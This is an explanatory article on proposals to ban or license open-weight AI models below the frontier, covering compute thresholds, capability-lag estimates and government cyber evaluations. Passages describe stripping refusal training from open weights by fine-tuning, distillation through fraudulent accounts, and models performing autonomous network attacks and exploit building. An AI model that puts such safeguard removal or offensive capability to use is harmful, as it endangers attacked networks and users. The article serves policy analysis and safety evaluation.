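# Should Open-Source AI Models Below the Frontier Be Banned?

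## What is an open-weight model, and what counts as the frontier?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With many of the best-known AI products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the company instead keeps the model on its own machines and sells access. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. Legislators and officials, above all in the United States, have proposed restrictions on open-weight models, and some of these restrictions would cover models well below the frontier. Critics call such restrictions overbroad because they would take away models that add little danger. Defenders answer that danger depends on what a model can do, which its distance from the frontier doesn't reliably show.

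DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, evaluated it in April 2026. CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, although the tests DeepSeek chose placed it only about two months behind. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-5 was more than a year old. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, would make it unlawful to import any AI technology developed in China. The import clause sets no threshold for capability or size, so it would cover V4 Pro as well as far weaker and far stronger models. TechInformed (2025) read the bill as barring Americans from downloading DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, with up to 20 years in prison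 for violations, though the clause itself does not mention downloads. AGORA (2025), a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

### Weights, training and compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the weights determine which token comes out next. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without asking permission.

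Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mentions adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging or compressing existing ones. For example, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship proprietary model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, according to a congressional investigation covered in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

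Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them, all without access to the stronger model's weights. The lawmakers behind that investigation allege that Chinese developers did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that the leading American labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

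Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in one Senate bill, its developer would have to use some 240 trillion tokens or build a much larger model.

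In this rule, N counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many of the largest models is a fraction of the total. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, but that figure alone is not enough to work out how much compute its training took. The formula also covers only initial training, while Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later refinement and from letting a model use more computing power on each answer. Two models with the same C can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do, so a compute threshold (a legal trigger set by training FLOP) and a capability threshold (one set by test results) may classify the same models differently.

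### Open weights, open source and access through a service

Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of sharing a model from closed to open. Nobody outside the company can use a fully closed model. Further along the scale, customers can use the model through a single application or through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests and receives answers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune through the API. In all these cases the weights stay with the company. Meta and DeepSeek give users the weights of Llama 4 and R1. The research project BigScience published data and code along with the weights of its model BLOOM, under a licence that restricts use. At the open end, the weights, data and code are all available without such restrictions.

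Strictly speaking, only that last arrangement is open source. The Open Source Initiative's demanding definition, which Frank describes in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, requires that the training data and method be public and that everyone be free to modify and redistribute the model. Llama doesn't qualify, both because of its licence and because its training code is missing. Frank still defends the looser usage, arguing that most users can cut costs, audit a model and customise it without being able to rebuild it from scratch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) counter in *Beyond the Binary* that the term overstates how transparent these releases are.

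Both points are fair, but a statute against "open-source" models in the strict sense would not cover Llama and DeepSeek, the kind of models the dispute is about. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball avoids this problem in a draft statute that defines open-weights release, open-source release, hosted access and on-device distribution separately.

People can also use an open-weight model through a service. Any company with servers can run the weights and sell access, and the Manhattan Institute notes that competition among these hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Every prompt to a hosted model goes to someone else's machine, whereas a downloaded copy can run entirely on the user's own. A ban on DeepSeek's app would therefore leave its weights in circulation, and the app could remain available if only downloading the weights were banned.

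### Why publishing weights differs from selling access

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Özcan and colleagues write that publication has "no undo button". Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Developers also cannot make everyone who has the old version install a fix. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that legal controls can work only at particular chokepoints after publication.

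A developer who withholds a harmless model can therefore publish it later, but one who publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. This is a good argument for caution before release, but a much weaker one for banning a model already on thousands of hard drives, since the people who delete their copies will mostly be the law-abiding ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House's unpublished framework for advanced models, from the summer of 2026, sets up cooperation before release and explicitly does not restrict open models afterwards.

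Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A company that sells access can train its model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The filters are separate software, which users running the model themselves can leave out. Further fine-tuning can reverse the refusal training, since that training is itself an adjustment of the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune for other purposes. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists harmful fine-tuning better than defences added later, but may weaken useful abilities.

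So anyone judging an open-weight model has to ask what it could do without its refusals. A weak model may still do little harm, because removing its refusals does not give it the ability to help with an attack. The usual framing is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues accept the idea but warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice, and that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

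### Three meanings of "frontier"

The frontier usually means the most capable model or models at a given time. A lagging model is less capable than these, and the capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level and the first open-weight model matching it. Whether a model counts as frontier can depend on which capability is tested. Just Security reported that Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

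Lawmakers often use "frontier" to mean the largest training runs. According to Congress Docket's summary, S. 2938, a Senate bill, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the high threshold is meant to capture only frontier-class models.

In commercial usage, "frontier models" are whatever the leading companies have released most recently. CAISI's results show that these are not always the most capable models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from a recent OpenAI generation, scored 749 on CAISI's combined scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 (the two models' margins of error overlap), and OpenAI's larger GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times V4 Pro's odds. A rule covering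 new products from leading American companies would include GPT-5.4 mini but not the Chinese V4 Pro, which is about as capable, while a rule covering only the most capable models would include neither.

### Relative and absolute lines

The line for restricting models can be set relative to the best model or at a fixed level of danger. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability is a single number. Let F be the capability of the best model today, D the level at which a model becomes dangerous enough to restrict, and c the capability of the model in question. A relative rule with margin k restricts the model if c ≥ F − k, so its threshold moves with F. An absolute rule restricts it if c ≥ D, where D stays fixed.

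While F is below D, the relative rule restricts models that are harmless by assumption. Once F exceeds D + k, the rule makes the opposite mistake. It allows models with c between D and F − k, which are dangerous, because they trail the frontier by more than k. Much of the disagreement over lagging models is about which of these situations we are in. The answer may depend on the type of harm, since D may differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons. D can also change, for example when defenders repair software that a model could have helped to attack.

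A fixed compute threshold mixes the two ideas. S. 2938 uses 10^26 operations to identify the frontier, but as training runs grow, models can cross that threshold while far behind the leading models. Better training methods may also allow models to reach the same capability with less compute than the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

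Other proposals base the threshold directly on danger. Mehr News' *Anthropic's Effort to Intervene in AI Legislation*, a Persian-language report relaying Reuters, describes an American bill under which the government would need a judge's order to stop a model, and could seek one only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. Hawley's import clause is a blanket ban, meaning it prohibits a whole category of models whatever each one can do, and it uses neither kind of threshold.

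### What a "ban" can forbid

People use the word for measures that bind very different parties. The American proposals include most of the possibilities:

- Training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a maximum of 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) described it.
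- Publication. S. 2938 would prohibit deployment of an advanced system unless its developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme, and the text on congress.wiki counts an open-source release as deployment.
- Hosting. The White House considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).
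- Commercial use. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which Axios' sources expected to cut off American access without a licence. It also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-weight models.
- Government use. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies. The lawmakers in Yeni Şafak's report want to extend this to all Chinese-developed models and to federal contract work.
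- Import. This is the route of Hawley's bill, which turns on where a model comes from.

Conditions can have the same effect as a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* calls a combination of sanctions, security warnings and liability for hosts an "effective ban", and Frank argues that a licensing regime would effectively close all models. Frank's claim seems too sweeping, because the effect depends on what the licence requires. Any developer with enough money can test a model before release, but no developer can monitor every user of published weights or shut down every copy on request, so a law requiring either would in effect ban open-weight publication.

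## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary partly because the gap differs by skill and partly because evaluators measure it differently.

### How evaluators compute a lag

Evaluators first give many models, open and closed, a set of tests and combine the results into one score per model. They then take an open-weight model with score S and find the earliest date on which a closed model scored S or more. The capability lag is

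lag = t_open − t_closed

where t_open is the open-weight model's release date and t_closed is that earlier date. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, applies this formula to an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with a score of 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. So GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in time and 9 points behind in capability, and neither number can be worked out from the other.

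Not every model takes every test, because old tests become too easy and new ones replace them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) deals with this through item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a capability c for each model and a difficulty b for each task from the record of which models solved which tasks. In simplified form,

odds of solving the task = 10^((c − b)/400)

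which is why every 200 points roughly triple the odds, as in CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5.5. A model that has taken only a few of the tests still gets a rating, but with a wider margin of error.

The lag for any single release is noisy because the closed frontier rises in steps. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.9, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, so it was eight months behind. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out thirteen days later and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind. The two open models' lags differ by three months, even though their scores are less than two points apart, well within the margins of error.

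### Epoch AI's estimates

Averaging over many releases removes some of this noise. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the exercise for the period since January 2026 and found a gap of four months, or 8 points. Edwards and Emberson describe the gap as slightly larger than before, but a one-month difference is too small to show that open-weight models are falling behind, given how much the figure moves from one release to the next.

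Epoch AI's newer results show longer lags, but each covers a single skill. Its research page, *Open-weight models*, includes a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, matching the level of closed models six to seven months earlier. These results don't show that the general lag has grown since May, because they come from different and narrower tests.

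Months and points are easy to confuse, so here is an illustration. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year. Four months of progress is then

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

which is less than the 8 points Edwards and Emberson measured. A slower frontier would make the mismatch worse. One likely reason is that a model's lag is fixed on its release date, while the gap in points changes whenever a better closed model appears. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro was about 6 points ahead of it in Epoch AI's table. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points, although K2.6's lag was still five months. Someone who hears "four months behind" may therefore underestimate how much better the best closed models currently are.

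### The British study of cyber tasks

General indexes mix skills that matter for safety with many that don't. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, covers only hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of which may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

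The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight call for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

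The second part tested whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI built simulated company networks for this. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind the frontier on this test, so the study's headline figure of four to seven months seems too low for it.

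AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. However, AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

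AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so by its own measure the cyber gap has narrowed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the lag for AI in general at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. AISI cautions that the new study covers only cyber capabilities, so the four-month lag it found doesn't show how far open-weight models trail in other areas, such as biology. AISI also cautions that the past lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

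### What a lag means for the length of tasks

Researchers often measure cyber capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the time a human expert would need for them. If that length doubles every m months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/m)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open-weight model can (2^(4/4.7)), and a seven-month lag means about 2.8 times as long (2^(7/4.7)). If the closed model could complete ten-hour tasks, the open-weight model could complete tasks of roughly three and a half to five and a half hours. This assumes that progress is smooth and that open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones, which the results for individual models only partly support.

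The security research firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks, which it tried out with ten professional security experts, to estimate how fast AI's offensive cyber capabilities are growing and how far open-weight models lag behind. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of tasks that AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models lag the best closed models by about 5.7 months. This would imply that open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

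Lyptus also found that performance depends heavily on the token budget for each task. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex solved half of the tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours, and with ten million it solved half of those that take 10.5 hours. At least for this model, using five times as many tokens made more difference than 5.7 months of progress.

A cheap model can make up for some of its lag by running longer. AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, one full run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But more runs help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and GLM-5.2 got stuck on average around step 11 of 32.

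### The evaluation of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to take the lead. Moonshot AI offered it as a service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes jointly tested it between those dates and published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, The Decoder reported. The most serious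 outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

The institutes also tested models on "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

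The institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than other models', and the institutes call the whole evaluation preliminary. They also switched off the American models' filters to measure the most those models could do. The evaluation therefore compares the version of Kimi K3 that anyone could soon download with versions of the American models that the public cannot use.

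The gap in exploit-building soon narrowed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. The authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how governments treat open-weight models. Their finding doesn't mean that the two models are equally good. Counting back Barry's six-to-seven-month gap from August gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have gained the same kind of ability while still scoring lower on cyber tasks overall.

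### Why the estimates differ

Several evaluators tested GLM-5.2 within a few weeks of each other, and their results show how much the measured lag depends on the test. Each lag below is the time between GLM-5.2's release on 16 June 2026 and the earlier release of the closed model it matched.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
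| Cyber rating, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| Overall rating, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

Some of the difference probably comes from tuning to benchmarks. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on published test problems or close imitations of them, so that its score overstates its ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Mythos Preview 80%. On SWE-Bench Verified,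 a public coding benchmark, they scored 75%, 87% and 90%. PortBench is also harder, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

Easy tests can hide a gap even if nobody has tuned a model for them. GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all scored 95% or more on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests alone would have shown almost no lag. On tests that are too hard, old models all score close to zero, and their order becomes mostly noise. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

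Closed models that the public cannot use also make the gap harder to measure. The gap is usually counted from a closed model's release, but its developer has had the model for some time by then. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release is six months behind what the company could do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count it as part of the frontier. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models when it estimated an eight-month gap, so non-public models cannot be the reason its estimate is twice Epoch's average.

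Kimi K3's skills are also too uneven for a single number of months to describe how far it trails the frontier. It is much weaker at building exploits than you would expect from its industry benchmark scores. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A distilled model, which is trained on a stronger model's answers, would mainly pick up the skills those answers display, and might miss ones that customers rarely see. That is plausible, but the test results alone can't confirm it.

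Finally, the result depends on how evaluators run the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a special prompt from Z.ai. Small changes like this can shift the lag by months, as they could have for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few private users own. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. The lag may therefore be longer for models people can run at home than for those a company or a well-funded attacker can run.

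### How much reassurance a lag gives

A model that lags behind the frontier can still be dangerous, though opponents of a restriction sometimes say that the lag makes it harmless. Suppose the frontier passes the danger level D in January and open-weight models are six months behind. The best open-weight model is still below D in June but above it by August, and it lags in both months because the frontier keeps moving. This would matter less in practice if the lag were several years, since governments and companies would have a long time to prepare. But with a lag of four to eight months, a lagging model can be better than anything that existed a year earlier.

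The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on the ECI in April 2026 than GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous August. If Barry's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 was at least as good at cyber tasks in August 2026 as any closed model released in 2025. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to them.

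A short lag also gives critics of bans a better argument than the label does. By the time an open-weight model reaches a given level, people have usually been using similarly capable closed models for months. If those models led to little harm, the open-weight model may well be safe too. The comparison is imperfect because the closed models' filters and account checks may have prevented some harm. It is also weaker for an ability like exploit-building, where the first closed model went only to selected defenders, so there is little public record of misuse.

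## Which bans have been proposed, and which models would they have caught?

Between 2023 and 2025, four organisations and one American senator made proposals that would have banned or licensed models below the frontier. None of the five has become law, but they still matter because critics and campaigners disagree about whether AI safety groups want to outlaw ordinary open-weight models or only a few very powerful ones. Some of the proposals covered models that people were already running on their own computers, while one covered no open-weight model known at the time.

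### A licence for anything better than Llama 2

The Center for AI Policy (2023), then a new advocacy group in Washington, announced that it was drafting a federal bill. The bill would create an authority to monitor AI hardware and license the development of "frontier AI", and would make developers liable for severe harms even if they had taken care. In the online discussion below the announcement, a representative defended the group's draft definition of frontier AI, under which a model would need a licence if it met any one of several criteria. These included training cost, the number of parameters, training on more than 1 trillion tokens, and a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects.

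The best open-weight model at the time was Meta's Llama 2, which scored 68.9%. The representative said the group had put the line just above that score on purpose. The argument was based on marginal risk. Regulating weaker models would achieve little, since anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead, but somebody might build a stronger model into something dangerous. The representative thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, and called the line "deliberately set well before catastrophe".

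This threshold was based on the best open-weight model, not on the frontier or a known level of danger. One commenter noted that GPT-4 could reach 89% with careful prompting, and another put 70% at about the level of ChatGPT 3.5. An open-weight developer could therefore be far behind OpenAI and still need a licence for any improvement on Llama 2. The representative accepted this, arguing that if governments ever tried to halt AI progress worldwide, someone could get around the halt by building on the best open-weight model, so the government should be able to stop that model from getting better.

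Other commenters defended an early limit for different reasons. One estimated about a 5% chance that a model with a thousand times the training compute of GPT-3.5 would pose a risk of catastrophe, and expected GPT-5 to reach that scale. On that view, a model could look harmless in 2023 and be only one or two generations away from a dangerous one.

The representative withdrew the token criterion after a critic pointed out that it covered nearly every language model of the previous six months, including the Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder families. The MMLU threshold stayed for the time being, although another critic had objected that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%.

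The two sides also measured the number of people affected in different ways. The representative was confident that the plan would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, because most of them work on small systems such as image classifiers or weather models. Critics replied that people had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times, and that a search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face found 3,276 models. Both sides can be right, because a rule may cover a small share of all AI development and still cover most work on open language models. The group changed its wording to say that the plan would regulate a few large labs "and people working with their models", which was more accurate but conceded a good deal to the critics.

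### The 10^23 line and Llama 2

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, best known for a one-sentence public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, sent proposed rules to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. The rules defined a "powerful AI system" as one that reached any of three example thresholds: 10^23 FLOP of training compute, 80 billion parameters, or a score above 70% on the MMLU benchmark. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who publicised the proposal, judged that the duties attached to such systems would have effectively banned their open release.

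Llama 2 shows how far such a definition reached. Meta released it in July 2023, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

which is more than eight times the threshold. The model had fewer than 80 billion parameters and scored just under 70% on MMLU, so it would have escaped the other two tests, but one was enough. Many of its fine-tuned versions would have failed the MMLU test as well.

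The smaller versions were trained on the same number of tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it would also have counted as powerful. The 7-billion-parameter version took about 8.4 × 10^22, just below the threshold. The 13-billion version can run on a good home computer, and it was not a frontier model when it came out, four months after GPT-4.

The Center for AI Safety described the threshold of 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. By the same formula, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold was about a third of GPT-3's compute. The organisation also wanted to update the threshold as training methods improved, which 1a3orn took to mean lowering it.

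Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is among the largest published estimates for a single model, though later models may have used more. By that estimate, Grok 4 took about 600 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 and 5,000 times the proposed line. A law with that line would now cover practically every language model people use for serious work, unless someone had raised it.

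In its July 2024 report on open weights, the NTIA advised against restricting the models then available. It recommended instead that the government monitor open weights and build the capacity to act.

### Did safety groups try to outlaw existing models?

1a3orn, who had argued with the Center for AI Policy's representative in 2023, made a broader charge against safety groups in January 2024. Users who worried about losing their open-weight models often heard that these groups wanted to ban only a few future ones. 1a3orn called this false, since several groups had proposed making it illegal to release models already in circulation, and others had proposed capping open-weight models at about the level they had then reached.

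Besides the Center for AI Safety's thresholds, 1a3orn cited a proposal from The Future Society, a think tank, for a category of models with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute or an MMLU score between 68% and 88%. Llama 2 met both criteria. Developers would have to monitor these models continuously and be able to withdraw them after deployment, and neither is possible once the weights are public. 1a3orn also cited the campaign group PauseAI, which suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. Another example was Jeffrey Ladish, the head of a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, who had urged the government to stop the release of Llama 2. 1a3orn acknowledged that not all safety groups wanted such rules.

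The Center for AI Policy's representative had already answered much of this in the 2023 discussion, while stressing that the answers were personal opinions:

- The bill would exempt existing open-weight models, since trying to withdraw them would be hopeless.
- The definition of frontier AI was wide because nobody can predict a model's exact abilities before training it. It marked the models over which the authority would have power, and the authority would restrict only some of them.
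- Models that met the definition but were clearly harmless would get a fast-track exemption.
- A later draft would have tiers, and developers in the lower tiers would only have to report their models.

The exemption addresses the fear that the government would take away models people already had, but not 1a3orn's main point, which is about what the same rule would have done if Congress had passed it earlier. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have exempted Llama 2 because the model came out before the bill. An equally harmless model with a score of 71%, released a month after the bill took effect, would have needed a licence. It is also unclear whether the exemption would have covered new fine-tuned versions of an exempt model.

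Whether the fast track would have worked is harder to judge. 1a3orn expected an authority with such a low threshold to receive thousands of applications for models that had nothing to do with catastrophe. It could examine each one and become so unpopular that politicians abolished it, or it could approve everything. A fast track would shorten the queue only if officials could tell with little testing which models were clearly harmless. They could probably do this for most fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, but for a new model somewhat better than any earlier open-weight model, they would have to do much of the testing that the fast track was meant to avoid.

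The group later changed its threshold. According to 1a3orn, it said in an interview that models were "high risk" if they used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute or scored above 85% on MMLU, and that nobody should be allowed to release such models openly. The new threshold did not cover Llama 2, but 1a3orn noted that it still covered Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 70B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens using some 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the new threshold. 1a3orn also doubted that MMLU is a sensible measure of danger. This seems right, because the exam mostly measures knowledge, and a high score doesn't show that a model can break into a network or guide someone through laboratory work.

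The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment*, a later submission to a federal advisory committee, supported hardware controls, regulation of frontier development and international cooperation. Congress has not created the licensing authority the group wanted.

### A ban on publication at 10^25 FLOP

In *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, written before the May 2024 summit in Seoul, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, asked governments to prohibit the open release of any model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Companies could still train such models and sell access to them, but the models would be regulated as high-risk systems. CFG also wanted to prohibit "long-term planning agents", systems that pursue complex plans and form goals of their own, until developers could show that these systems were safe.

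It argued for treating publication separately because training an advanced model takes a great deal of money and expertise, but using one for harm can be cheap once the weights are available. Its authors included Bengüsu Özcan and Max Reddel, who later co-wrote *Beyond the Binary*.

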